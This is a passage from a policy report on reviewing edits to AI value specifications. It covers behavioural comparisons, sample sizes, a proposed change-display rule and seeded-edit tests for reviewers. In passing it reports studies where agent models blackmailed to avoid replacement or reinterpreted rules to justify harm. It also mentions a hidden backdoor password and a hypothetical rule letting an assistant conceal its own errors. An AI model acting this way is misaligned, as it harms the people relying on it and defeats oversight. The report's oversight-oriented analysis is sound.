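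The wells bill is simple enough to analyse in the same way. If a first test has found contamination, the Commissioner's power to close the well depends on three yes-or-no facts, which can combine in eight ways. Existing law and the bill give the same result for six combinations and different results for these two.

| County had 30 days' notice? | Second test confirms? | Residents have other water? | Existing law | Bill |
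|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | May not close | May close |
| Yes | No | Yes | May not close | May close |

A legislator could decide whether to support the bill from these two rows without reading section 4. If the bill had reworded the whole section without changing its effect, the table would have been empty, no matter how many changes a redline showed.

Real policies have too many combinations to check one at a time, so Margrave turns each policy into a decision diagram, a kind of flowchart that merges identical branches, and compares the diagrams. Administrators don't have to guess in advance what might go wrong, which is a large advantage over searching a redline for particular dangers.

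Nobody can do this for a value specification. A request to a computer system has a fixed set of attributes, such as the user's role and the type of record, but a conversation with a model can contain anything. People can also disagree about what a sentence of the specification requires in a given case. The table above, for example, assumes that residents either have other water or don't, but a weekly delivery of bottled water might make that hard to say. A model also learns from the text imperfectly, rather than executing it as a computer executes a policy, and may answer the same question differently on different occasions. A developer can therefore only test a sample of cases and estimate the rest.

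### Comparing answers under two texts

A behavioural comparison shows how a model's answers to the same test cases differ under the old and new specifications. For example, the invented edit about false premises changed "correct the premise before answering" to "answer without endorsing the premise". A developer could test this edit as follows.

1. Choose a set of cases, such as the question about how long to boil well water to remove lead.
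2. Have the same model answer every case under the old text and under the new text.
3. Give each pair of answers to a grader, who doesn't know which is which, and ask whether the difference would matter to the person asking.
4. Have the model answer every case a second time under the old text, and ask the grader to compare the two old answers in the same way.
5. Subtract the share of cases that differed between the two old runs from the share that differed between old and new.
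6. Report the changed cases by topic, with both answers for some of them.

Without the second run of the old text, the developer would mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the edit. *Beyond Recall* (2026), a study of personalized assistants, ran into this problem. The researchers gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a written description of a person's patterns of behaviour, then replaced the sentence that seemed most relevant to the question with neutral filler of the same length. In 16 cases, this had no clear effect. Some of the variation they saw came from rerunning the model, even though they had set its temperature, which controls randomness, to zero.

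The researchers attribute this to other sentences in the description that reinforced the same pattern. The same could happen with a value specification that repeats its main ideas, so a deletion that looks alarming in a redline may change behaviour very little. But 16 cases is a small sample, and the researchers chose which sentence to remove by counting the words it shared with the question and a related passage, so they may sometimes have removed the wrong one.

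Graders make mistakes too. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues had three AI models judge whether 5,000 answers complied with the Model Spec. On average, two graders agreed about 72% of the time, compared with about 52% expected by chance given how often each one flagged a problem. This gives a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One grader accepted the model's outline because nothing in it was false, while another judged it inaccurate because of the omissions.

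Deciding whether two answers differ in a way that matters is probably easier than deciding whether one answer complies with a long document. It still takes judgment, and a grader that is too strict will count every change of tone. Because the same grader also compares the two old runs, the subtraction removes some of this error.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose an edit changes the answer in 0.1% of conversations. If a developer tests n random conversations, the chance that at least one is affected is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. For 1,000 conversations this is 63%, so the developer has more than a one in three chance of testing no affected conversations. Reaching 95% takes about 3,000 conversations. In a service with 100 million conversations a day, the edit would change 100,000 answers daily.

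Even 3,000 random cases would be too few to recognize the effect, because the affected cases have to stand out from ordinary variation between runs. Suppose two runs of the old text differ in 4% of cases. The table shows what a developer could expect from 1,000 random cases, and from 200 cases written to test the edit, if the edit affects 30% of the 200.

| | 1,000 random cases | 200 targeted cases |
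|---|---|---|
| Old text against old text | 40 differ | 8 differ |
| Old text against new text | 41 differ | 66 differ |
| Difference | 1 | 58 |

With random cases, the developer couldn't tell an effect of one case from chance, and would need roughly 300,000 cases before the expected effect was even twice its standard error, the usual measure of chance variation. With 200 targeted cases, one-fifth as many as in the first test, the effect is obvious. The subtraction slightly understates the effect, because the edit affects 60 of the 200 cases and a couple of those would have differed anyway.

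The developer can learn more about a case by running it several times under each text. If the model corrects the mistake about lead in nine of ten answers under the old text and two of ten under the new, the edit is almost certainly responsible. Repetition also reveals smaller shifts, such as from nine in ten to seven in ten, which one pair of answers would usually miss. Repeating every case is practical for 200 cases but much less so for 300,000.

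A targeted set can't show how common the change will be. A reader who saw "33% of cases changed" might conclude that a third of all conversations would be different. If only one conversation in 300 contains a false premise of this kind, the edit would affect about a third of those, or roughly 0.1% of all conversations. A fair report would give both the share of test cases that changed and the estimated share of all conversations, which the developer would need data on real conversations to calculate.

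### Choosing cases that could reveal an edit

For the edit about false premises, useful cases would include questions based on mistaken beliefs about medicine, law and trivial matters, along with questions whose premises are true or disputed. A language model can write many of these quickly. It is harder to find the cases where the answer depends on the specification's wording.

Zhang and colleagues developed one way to search for them. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and drew 150,000 random pairs. Models then wrote requests that set the two values in each pair against each other, plus versions in which the user leaned strongly toward one side. Removing refusals and incomplete attempts left more than 410,000 scenarios, of which the researchers analysed a diverse set of about 300,000.

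Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. Claude 4 Opus, one of the twelve, wrote a seven-point scale for each request, ranging from strongly opposing a value to strongly favouring it. The researchers used that scale to score all twelve answers to the request. In more than 70,000 scenarios, the answers diverged widely across most of the models.

These disagreements often pointed to problems in the text. The researchers checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, by majority vote of the three graders. All five failed in 9.7% of the scenarios where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. In some of these scenarios, two principles seemed to conflict, so a model that satisfied one would break the other. For instance, a model might have to assume a request for sensitive information had a legitimate purpose while also avoiding possible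 harm.

A developer could search for the effects of an edit in much the same way. It would generate many requests, compare the answers under the old and new texts rather than across twelve models, and have people read the largest differences. Because this search would target consequential changes, the developer could not use it to estimate how often they occur.

Anthropic already tests its models where its constitution should make a difference. *Constitutional Adherence*, a summary of one of the company's evaluations, describes an investigator model that looks for conflicts in 40 areas where the constitution departs from what a generally well-behaved model would do. Cases outside those areas would be of little use for showing the constitution's effect, because a model that had never seen it might give the same answer.

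But targeted tests can miss effects that nobody thought to test for, and training on a narrow subject can change behaviour elsewhere. A large random sample is a weak test for rare effects, but it may catch a broad one that nobody expected, such as a slightly colder tone in every conversation after an edit about legal advice.

### OpenAI's compliance tests

OpenAI's published tests measure something related but different. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that cover 225 clauses of the Model Spec. In one, a developer tells the model to reply with one haiku no matter what, and a user asks for three. The model passes only if it writes one haiku and nothing else.

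GPT-5 Thinking grades each answer using the Model Spec and a short rubric for that conversation. It gives five scores from 1 to 7, and the answer counts as compliant if the median is 6 or 7. Researchers reviewed all the prompts and rubrics, and tested the rubrics on sample answers that people had already labelled. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, o3 in 80%, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

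Guo and Wolfe describe the result as a "low-resolution view", and advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously because they don't reflect how often each situation arises or how much it matters. The conversations are also text-only and mostly simple. The overall score is a very coarse measure of what an edit did. There are between two and three conversations per clause, so even if an edit reversed the answer to every conversation about one clause, the score would typically move by less than half a percentage point.

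A compliance score could also stay the same when behaviour had changed completely. Suppose OpenAI made the edit about false premises and trained a new model to follow it. The old model would comply with the old text by correcting the mistake about lead, and the new model would comply with the new text by leaving the mistake alone. Both would pass, so comparing their scores would not reveal that the new model gave the person with the well a much worse answer.

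Two answers can comply with the same specification and still differ a great deal. Zhang and colleagues sampled 1,000 scenarios from those with high disagreement among OpenAI's models, and all five models passed in 17.9% of them. When one user asked how to build tools for self-defence, every model refused to explain how to make a firearm, but some suggested safer ways to protect oneself and others offered no alternative. An edit to the specification that made a model stop suggesting alternatives would not affect its score.

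The rubrics also need to be checked, because they are separate documents and a redline of the Model Spec would not show whether they had been updated. If OpenAI changed a clause but forgot to update its rubric, the grader would receive the new rule along with instructions based on the old one.

In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan argues that developers should report how closely their models follow their specifications and how they try to ensure it. Such reports would show whether a published text is a good guide to behaviour. Readers would still need a comparison of behaviour before and after a change, and for that the test conversations are probably more useful than the scores. OpenAI could publish the old and new answers to the same 596 prompts so readers can see what changed.

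### Reading the new text or training on it

Reviewers can compare a model's behaviour under the old and new specifications in two ways. They can place each version in the model's context, the material it reads before replying, or they can train a separate model with each version. Training is slower and far more expensive, but it comes closer to what users will eventually experience.

Testing an edit by placing the new text in the model's context can understate or overstate the effect of training on it. A model already trained on the old specification may keep following it despite reading the new one, while a sentence in context may influence the model more than the same sentence would after training. *Character training side effects* compares the two methods by training models on different constitutions, scoring each model on its own constitution and on the others, and then repeating the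 exercise with prompts instead of training. Prompting had a similar effect to training, with somewhat stronger side effects. A developer who tested an edit only in context might therefore get the main effect roughly right but overestimate the changes elsewhere.

Giving a model the document and recording its answers is closer to training than it looks, because developers often produce training data this way. The newsletter Interconnects describes training a model on its own explanations of itself, written with a constitution in context. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of conversations in which users ask for advice about ethical dilemmas. Claude drafted each reply and then rewrote it with the relevant section of the constitution in context. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of tests, compared with about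 1% when they included it.

So an edit to the relevant section could reach the next model through those rewritten replies. Before anyone paid for the training, a reviewer could compare the replies Claude writes under the old and new sections to see how the training material would change. The comparison would not show how the trained model would apply what it had learned to other situations.

Two models trained on the same text will still differ slightly because training involves random choices. A developer therefore needs to train at least two models on the old text to know how much difference to expect by chance. That may be practical only with small models, whose behaviour may not match the flagship model's.

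System prompts, like the ones that caused trouble at xAI, can be tested directly by placing the text in context, because that is how they are used. Neither method would have helped with a change like OpenAI's in April 2025, because there was no new text to test. OpenAI would have had to give the same cases to the released model and its planned replacement, then compare their responses. That comparison detects changes from any source, but it can't identify the source.

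Developers have done informal comparisons for years. Anthropic's 2024 account of training Claude's character, quoted in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 13*, says the training "relies on human researchers closely checking how each trait changes the model's behavior". This checking is easier when researchers add one trait at a time than when they rewrite a long document.

### How far the text shapes behaviour

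A redline or a behavioural comparison of two texts would not be much use if the specification had little influence on its model. Askell and colleagues write that the constitution's content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". The best way to test such a claim is to change the document and keep the rest of the training the same.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, compared the effects of two specifications on a small model's behaviour. The specifications gave different reasons for the same preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. One based them on a belief that things should be affordable, and the other on a fondness for American culture. The researchers trained one copy of the model on documents discussing the first specification and another on documents discussing the second, then trained both on identical conversations about cheese.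 Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper things in subjects such as art and transportation, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

The reasons determined what the model did on every other subject, but a reviewer might have considered them less important than the preferences, which the model had to express. A redline would mark an edit to an explanation as clearly as an edit to a rule, but a reader looking for changed rules might skip the explanation.

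In a second experiment, Li and colleagues wrote three specifications with the same five rules. The first had only the rules, the second added explanations, and the third instead added detailed subrules, making it about as long as the second. They trained models on each specification and tested them as email agents that discovered they might be replaced and could prevent it by causing harm. Models trained on the rules alone sometimes reinterpreted them to justify the harm. For one model, this happened 20% of the time with the rules alone, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. An editor who kept every rule but cut the explanations could therefore make a model less safe.

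Documents worked best when combined with example conversations. Together they reduced harmful behaviour in these tests from 68% to 5% for one model and from 54% to 7% for another, and neither reduced it nearly as much alone. However, with enough example conversations that included written reasoning, the second model did about as well without the documents. A specification's wording may have less influence as other training increases. *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports a follow-up on Gemini 3 Flash, a much more capable model, in which training on conversations instilled the traits described in a short document robustly enough to affect behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

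Kutasov and colleagues found that training Claude models on documents about the constitution, along with stories about admirable AIs, cut the rate of blackmail in a test from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The constitution does not directly mention the test scenarios, so the models were applying what they had learned to new situations. But the comparison was with a model that had not seen the documents, so it doesn't show that different wording would have produced a different result. Kutasov and colleagues allow that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

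OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, also from 2026, gives some reason to take that possibility seriously. Researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AIs that behaved well, a second on the same number about AIs that behaved badly, and a third on neither set. All three then received the same reasoning training. On questions similar to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. In more realistic conversations, the first two mostly scored about the same, and both did as well as the third or better. In tests where the models acted as agents, average scores did not differ significantly.

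The documents were stories and articles about AI behaviour, not a specification, and the researchers deliberately left out the safety training that usually follows. Those differences may explain why Li and colleagues got a stronger result. But if stories about bad AIs can improve a model's behaviour as much as stories about good ones, an improvement after training on a document is weak evidence that the model learned what the document recommends. The cheese experiment is more convincing because it compared two documents with different content.

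Evidence from released models is harder to interpret. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* divided Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable statements and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197, then tested models under pressure in long conversations. The violation rate fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6, and from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for a version of GPT-5.2. The researchers could not tell how much of this drop came from training on the specifications. Better training in general or models recognizing that they were being tested might also explain it.

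An article in Lawfare argues that Anthropic's presentation of the constitution does not make clear enough where the power to shape AI behaviour lies. The sycophancy episode supports a version of that argument, since the people who chose the reward changed ChatGPT's behaviour without editing the Model Spec. The experiments suggest that wording also influences behaviour, at least when a developer trains on it directly. Outsiders can't measure how much a particular edit influenced a particular model, because only the developer can train the same model again with the old text.

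## A change-display rule for AI value specifications

Developers usually adopt a revised value specification before outsiders can read it. A display rule therefore has to apply mainly inside the company, before anyone approves the revision. Most published proposals instead address who should be consulted about a change or when the public should hear of it.

### Published proposals

Anthropic expects to keep revising Claude's constitution, but Mowshowitz points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that the document names nobody who has to approve the changes. Mowshowitz thinks it is far too early to make the text hard to amend. Instead, Anthropic could promise to consult Amanda Askell, one of the constitution's lead authors, and the latest Claude Opus model on every change, and to announce when it overrides either.

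This would take almost no effort, and outsiders would know where to look if an override were announced. But the public would hear about a harmful edit only if one of the two advisers noticed it, and an adviser who received a clean copy of a long document could easily miss one changed word. The advisers might also miss the same things, since Claude learns from a text that Askell helped to write. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic could not change the constitution without later models knowing, because discussion of the current text will appear throughout their training data. Later models would plausibly notice a change to a famous passage, but they are much less likely to notice a changed conjunction.

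Speaking only for himself at Yale Law School in March 2026, Joe Carlsmith, the constitution's other lead author, argued that a company should publish the constitution of any model in significant use, including internal use, and publish changes soon after making them (Carlsmith, 2026, *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*). Then, if the company deletes a prohibition on its own misuse of the model, the public will find out and can protest. Carlsmith acknowledged that a company might not publish the change, or that nobody might react. His example was a long constitution replaced by an order to do whatever the chief executive says. Anyone would notice that change, but few people would protest an edit they missed when reading the text.

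Other proposals would involve the public earlier. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) suggests a People's AI Constitution Council but leaves its details open. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) describes a process for an open-source national model, using Denmark as the example. Changes would have to be transparent, with no "silent edits", and every statement would be traceable to a source that justifies it. If people still disagreed after deliberation, the document would print a minority wording beside the main one. In the paper's simulation, the text stayed stable even when half the citizens acted in bad faith, provided that people with good intentions held three quarters of the seats on the deciding committee. The simulation is about bad intentions, but a well-meaning committee can still approve an edit it has misread.

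The procedure closest to a display rule comes from *EIO-Agents* (2026), a technical standard that sets out a format for records of what AI agents did. Anyone who wants to change the standard's meaning must name every affected item and explain the effect on existing records. The public then has at least 14 days to comment before the maintainers decide. This procedure is easier to apply to a standard with exactly defined terms than to a value specification, where people may disagree about whether an edit changes the meaning. A display rule for value specifications therefore can't depend on the drafter's judgment of whether the meaning has changed.

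### A model rule

The rule in this table is this report's own proposal, and no developer has adopted it. "Approvers" are the people whose consent a developer requires before it adopts a revision.

| Clause | Proposed text | Legislative feature it copies or repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trigger | This rule applies to any change to a value specification, to the list of models it covers, or to other text that governs how a model behaves. Such text includes guidelines, policies, system prompts, grading instructions and rulings on what the specification means. Minor changes are not exempt. | Repairs the Ramseyer rule, which covers only bills that expressly amend a statute |
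| 2. Base text | The display compares the proposal with the last approved version. If anyone edits the proposal, the developer updates the display before approvers decide. | Extends the House's 1961 reform to edits made after the committee stage |
| 3. Redline and clean text | Approvers receive a redline of the whole text, including authority levels and formatting, and a clean copy. | Copies the comparative print and adds the readable new text that many state constitutions require |
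| 4. Tracing table | If a revision moves, merges or splits provisions, a table traces each old provision to its new place and each new one to its source, with a redline of every matched pair. | Copies the disposition table and adds the wording, which that table omits |
| 5. Affected passages | The display lists unamended passages whose effect may change, and explains why. | Extends a duty that the House places only on its Appropriations Committee |
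| 6. Behavioural comparison | The display compares the model's answers to the same cases under both texts, and shows how much answers vary when the text stays the same. | Has no direct counterpart; a committee's cost estimate comes nearest |
| 7. Authorship | For each edit, the display records who asked for it, which person or AI model wrote the words, the reason, and any reviewer's objection. | Repairs a gap that left members of Congress tracing the origin of the 2004 and 2006 provisions afterwards |
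| 8. Independence | Someone who did not draft the revision prepares the display. Any AI model that helps must come from a different family than the models that drafted it. | Copies the lawyers' check on EU recasts |
| 9. Errors | Approval without a complete display has no effect. If an error in the display could have misled approvers, the developer stops using the new text until they have decided again on a corrected display. | Copies the return of a bill to committee and replaces the "substantial compliance" test |
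| 10. Waivers | Approvers may waive named clauses for a named change if delay would risk serious harm. The developer publishes the waiver and the reason at once. The waiver expires after 14 days, and the old text then returns unless approvers have adopted the change with a full display. Restoring the last approved text needs no new display. | Replaces the House's blanket waivers and the Senate exemption that needs no reasons |
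| 11. Publication | The developer publishes the display when it begins to use the new text. It may black out dangerous details if it explains why and an outside expert confirms that the hidden part contains nothing else. | Copies the publication of committee reports |

### Which changes count

Clause 1 is broad because one line outside the main document can quickly change a model's behaviour. In 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures showing Founding Fathers and Nazi soldiers as Black and brown people. AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* traces this to a prompt that told the model to specify different genders and ethnicities and not to reveal that instruction. Lawfare notes that Anthropic shares its system prompts but some other developers keep theirs private.

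The clause also covers rulings. *Courts for AI Constitutions* (Darmon and Reed, 2026) proposes that each developer set up an internal court of perhaps five to seven full-time staff to decide hard cases about what the specification means. The developer would publish the rulings and train models on them. This could refine vague rules more gradually than periodic rewriting does. But if the court ruled that errors costing less than $100 are too trivial to mention, it would narrow a duty to disclose errors without changing its wording.

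The list of covered models matters for a similar reason. Askell and colleagues wrote the constitution for Anthropic's general-access models, and say that some specialized models don't fully fit it. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) reports that Anthropic told TIME that models for the US military would not necessarily be trained on the same constitution. If a developer moved a model from one document to another, a redline of either document would show no changes, even though the model's rules had changed.

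Exempting copy edits, which a developer might reasonably want to do, would require somebody to decide which edits qualify before anyone else had seen them. Claude's constitution prohibits Claude from deceiving someone into thinking they are "talking with a person". A reader whom Mowshowitz quotes objected that the word should be "human", because the document elsewhere uses "person" in a sense that includes Claude. An editor could make that change as a style correction, even though it would mean taking a position on what Claude is.

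Routine adjustments can also change more than anyone intended. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened how long GPT-5.2 thinks at two of its settings, and by mistake shortened a third, which it restored on February 4. A list of everything that had changed would probably have exposed the mistake at once. Thinking time isn't a value, but someone editing a value specification could change a paragraph by accident in the same way.

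This rule could give approvers too much to read. In August, ConductAtlas (2026), a site that automatically compares successive versions of AI companies' documents, issued a "low severity" notice because OpenAI had replaced one link in a list of related pages. An approver who received hundreds of such notices might stop reading them. But Clause 1 does not require equal attention for every edit. The person preparing the display can group mechanical changes, so that a new name for the assistant takes up one line with a count of the places affected. The developer can also run one behavioural comparison for the whole revision, with most of its cases aimed at the edits that look substantive. If 300 edits remained and each took a minute, reading them all would take five hours. That is a lot of work for one tired reviewer, but it would cost very little compared with training a model.

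### One edit from "unless" to "even if"

Suppose a developer's specification contains this rule.

> 7.2 The assistant may correct an error in its earlier work without mentioning it, unless someone may have relied on the error.

An assistant compiling well-test results for a county lists a contaminated well as safe, and the county tells residents they can drink the water. A week later the assistant notices its mistake. Under section 7.2, it has to tell the county. If an editor changed "unless" to "even if" in that section, the assistant could correct the table without telling the county, and people would keep drinking from the well.

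Suppose also that the edit is part of a larger revision that moves the rule to a section on working efficiently. The display first identifies the texts.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Base text | Version 8, the last approved version |
| Proposed text | Version 9, draft 6 |
| Models covered | All general-access models |
| Edits since approvers last received a display | One, in section 12.4 |

The approver learns from the last line that somebody changed the proposal after the previous display. If the developer had kept using the display for draft 5, where the rule still had "unless", the approver would have studied an accurate account of an outdated draft. Clause 2 therefore requires a new comparison with version 8, not just a redline of the two drafts.

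The version number also has to match the text the developer is using. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute noted that the only public constitution for Claude dated from May 2023, and that outsiders didn't know which version Anthropic was using in production. Approvers would learn little from a redline against a text the company had already abandoned.

The tracing table shows where the rules went.

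| Old provision | New provision | Wording changed? |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1, sources | 7.1 | No |
| 7.2, errors | 12.4 | Yes |
| 7.3, uncertainty | 7.2 | No |

The redline then sets the matched texts together.

> 12.4 (formerly 7.2) The assistant may correct an error in its earlier work without mentioning it, ~~unless~~ *even if* someone may have relied on the error.

A simple comparison program would probably have struck out all of old section 7.2 and inserted all of 12.4 many pages later. The words "even if" would have looked no different from the rest of the inserted sentence, and an approver who recognized the rule might have assumed that it had only moved. Because the table matches the two provisions, the approver can see that the exception is gone. Separately, the clean copy helps the approver judge whether the new rule would be acceptable if the old one had never been written.

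The list of affected passages covers text that the editor left alone.

| Unamended passage | Why its effect may change |
|---|---|
| 2.1 "The assistant should not leave people with false beliefs that it caused." | Conflicts with the new rule on errors, and the specification doesn't settle which prevails |
| 9.3 "In long tasks, the assistant keeps a list of errors that it must disclose." | Section 12.4 no longer requires any disclosure, so the list may always be empty |
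| Guideline for agents: "Section 7.2 applies to automated tasks." | Section 7.2 is now the rule on uncertainty |

The approver learns that the edit contradicts section 2.1. A model trained on both passages might follow either one, so the harm could be smaller than it appears from the redline, or just less predictable. No one can be certain that a list of affected sections is complete. But a specification of a hundred pages is much shorter than federal law, and a reviewer or an AI model can check whether each section would now apply differently.

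Some people would object that a reader who jumps between marked words may misunderstand a text that depends on its overall picture of a character. Anthropic, for example, calls its constitution a "holistic document". This is a good reason to give approvers the clean copy and ask them to read it first, but it doesn't seem to justify withholding the redline, since nobody can tell from the clean copy that an earlier version said "unless". The objection is stronger when a developer rewrites everything, because a tracing table may then contain mostly doubtful matches.

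Carlsmith distinguishes between a model that treats its constitution as law and keeps asking what the text requires, and one that training has given values that match the text, so that it acts honestly without consulting the section on honesty. Carlsmith says that Anthropic mainly takes the second approach. In that case, even a careful reader can't work out from the words alone what an edit will do, so the behavioural comparison is especially useful for such documents. For the rule on errors, the comparison might produce these invented figures.

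| Cases in which the assistant disclosed its error | Old text | Old text, run again | New text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cases where someone had relied on the error | 96 | 95 | 31 |
| 100 cases where nobody had | 42 | 40 | 39 |

The approver learns that the edit changes behavior almost only in cases where people could be hurt. The 31 remaining disclosures may be due to section 2.1 or to habits the model already had. Someone should choose the cases and what to count before looking at the new text's results. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a content classification system whose test suite is regenerated whenever its constitution changes. Such tests wouldn't work here because they would judge each version by a different standard, as compliance scores do.

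After training, the developer should repeat the comparison with the finished model. Chan warns that a developer might respond to public criticism by changing its specification without changing the model's behaviour. In that case, the second comparison would show no difference even though the redline showed an improvement.

### Who wrote the words

The last part of the display is the authorship record.

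| Item | Entry for section 12.4 |
|---|---|
| Request | An editor asked for "smoother wording" |
| Words written by | The developer's drafting model |
| Reason given | "Improves flow" |
| Objections | None recorded |

The approver learns from this that apparently nobody decided to change the policy, and can ask the editor whether the change was intended. Care is especially important here because an AI model wrote a sentence that lets AI models keep quiet about their own mistakes.

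The record has to show separately who requested a change and who wrote the new wording. In the classification system just mentioned, a person identifies a problem and gives a direction, such as that the system should not flag professional criticism. An AI model then rewrites the relevant sections, checks them against the rest of the document and returns them for the person to accept or reject. Crediting both for the edit would help nobody, because the same credit would apply to every edit. Even separate credits may be inaccurate, since an editor may paste in a model's sentence without saying so, or rewrite half of it. Approvers should therefore not treat a human name as evidence that an edit is safe.

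The entry for objections is based on Beltoft and colleagues' argument that a record of dissent gives later drafters a ready alternative and shows whether one group keeps losing. The entry would also preserve the advice that Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to seek from Askell and Claude Opus. Writing a brief explanation may improve the decision itself, since OpenAI reports that its staff can often reach real consensus on the Model Spec, especially when they have to write down the tradeoffs precisely.

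It matters little who runs the program that marks differences between two texts, but independence matters for tasks that take judgment, such as matching old provisions with new ones, listing affected passages and choosing test cases. An editor who believed that the change only improved the flow would see no reason to test it on contaminated wells, and a model that had made the same mistake might not either. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* recommends checking a document with models from different companies, because models from the same family share biases. A developer unwilling to send an unpublished draft to a competitor's service could run an open-weight model on its own computers, although that model might be less capable.

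### Errors, emergencies and secrets

A bill sent back to committee has usually harmed nobody yet, but a developer may discover a faulty display weeks after starting to train a model on the new text. Clause 9 would then require the developer to stop, and perhaps to retrain the model. That would be very expensive, so the developer has a strong incentive to check the display before training begins, but people would also be tempted to call every error harmless. The test in clause 9 is therefore whether the error could have misled an approver, however careful the person preparing the display was. A missing comma in the redline of section 12.4 normally could not, but an unmarked "even if" could.

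Outsiders would have limited means of enforcing the rule. The AI Futures Project, which wants developers to publish their prompts and specifications, expects ordinary corporate law to deter lies. If a company published one specification and trained its model on another, an employee could report it, and the company might face charges of securities fraud. The group wants whistleblower protection to support such reports. These measures might deter a company from keeping a secret second specification, but they would do little about a display that omitted an edit by mistake.

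A government could make parts of the rule compulsory. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) argues that a US law requiring developers to disclose their constitutions would probably be constitutional, since the government may require "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures. A law dictating which values a constitution expresses, or requiring a company to call its model unbiased, would probably be unconstitutional. On that reasoning, a compulsory redline looks fairly safe. A compulsory list of passages whose effect has changed is less certain, because it contains the company's opinions about meaning. The government has more freedom as a customer and could decline to buy models from developers who don't supply change displays.

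A duty of this kind could also make specifications worse. Chan raises this concern about reports on how well models follow their specifications, which might lead developers to write vaguer rules or leave out the difficult ones. A company that found the display burdensome could replace section 7.2 with "The assistant handles its errors sensibly" and then change what it meant by "sensibly" through training. The redline would show the replacement of the old rule but none of the later changes in meaning. Clause 1 would catch those changes only if they were made in written guidance.

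Delay is a serious objection when a model is already doing harm, so clause 10 lets a developer restore the last approved text immediately, which is the quickest remedy in most emergencies. OpenAI did the equivalent with a model in June 2025, when it rolled back a version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. New text is riskier because people who write quickly under pressure are likely to make mistakes. Darmon and Reed complain that specifications stay frozen between releases until a public backlash prompts just such a quick rewrite. Under clause 10, a developer could still add an emergency instruction within the hour, but would have to prepare the full display within two weeks. The exact period matters less than having the waiver expire automatically, so that nobody has to remember to end it.

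Publishing a change display could help attackers. Frazier (2026), in *A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism*, accepts that very detailed disclosure of behavioural training could give bad actors "a roadmap" for undermining it. A redline can reveal more than the specification alone. If a developer adds a sentence to close a loophole, attackers could use the marked sentence to look for that loophole in older models still in service.

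Approvers need to see these details, but the public doesn't always. The AI Futures Project would let a company black out passages such as a list of dangerous bomb-making techniques, if it explained the omission and outside experts confirmed that the passage contained no other instructions. Clause 11 adopts this idea. A company would find it hard to justify blacking out the edit to section 12.4 on these grounds, because knowing that an assistant may hide its errors helps the people who rely on it far more than it helps attackers.

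### Testing reviewers with seeded edits

An approver who receives all this material may trust it too much. Abiri argues that people confuse transparency with legitimacy, and that publishing a constitution doesn't make its authors answerable to the people it affects. A display rule wouldn't change that. Carlsmith mentions another danger, a hidden password that makes a model drop its restrictions for whoever knows it. Comparing texts wouldn't reveal this, and comparing answers would reveal it only if a tester happened to use the password.

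Reviewers may also miss an edit even when the display is perfect. A developer can measure this with seeded edits, which are known changes added to a copy of a real revision. Reviewers get the copy, with perhaps 20 consequential edits added, in the usual display. The seeded edits should vary, and might include a changed exception, a lower authority level and a rule moved into commentary. Reviewers should get credit only for explaining what an edit does, since pointing to a marked word doesn't show that they understood it. The copy should also contain harmless edits, because otherwise a reviewer who flagged everything would get a perfect score. The developer must keep the copy away from any system that trains or runs models, in case a seeded edit ends up in the real specification.

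Suppose that a reviewer catches 16 of the 20. The detection rate is 80%, but with so few seeds luck has a large influence. A common way to find the range of true rates that fits such a result is Wilson's formula, where p is the observed rate, n is the number of seeds and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.8 and n = 20, the interval runs from about 58% to 92%, so the developer can't tell whether the reviewer misses about two edits in five or one in twelve. Even a perfect score of 20 would be compatible with a true rate as low as 84%. The interval narrows as results accumulate. If reviewers caught 192 of 240 seeds over twelve revisions, the rate would still be 80%, but the interval would run from 74% to 85%.

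A second reviewer helps, but often less than expected. If two reviewers each miss 20% of edits and their errors are independent, 4% of edits (0.2 × 0.2) will get past both. Usually, though, some edits are hard for everyone, so more than 4% will get past both.

| Type of edit | Share of all edits | Missed by each reviewer | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Hard | 20% | 80% | 64% |
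| All edits | 100% | 20% | 13% |

The pair misses more than three times as many edits as the simple calculation predicts. If both reviewers missed the same edits, the second would add nothing. A developer can measure the overlap by counting the seeds that both reviewers missed, and try to reduce it by giving them different instructions or pairing a person with an AI model.

Seeded edits can also test the display itself, which should be held to a much stricter standard. In *EIO-Agents*, the record verifier must pass a self-test by catching all 31 defects placed in a valid record, including one that lowers a decision from "BLOCK" to "REVIEW". A comparison program should likewise mark every seeded edit, because fatigue can't make it miss a word.

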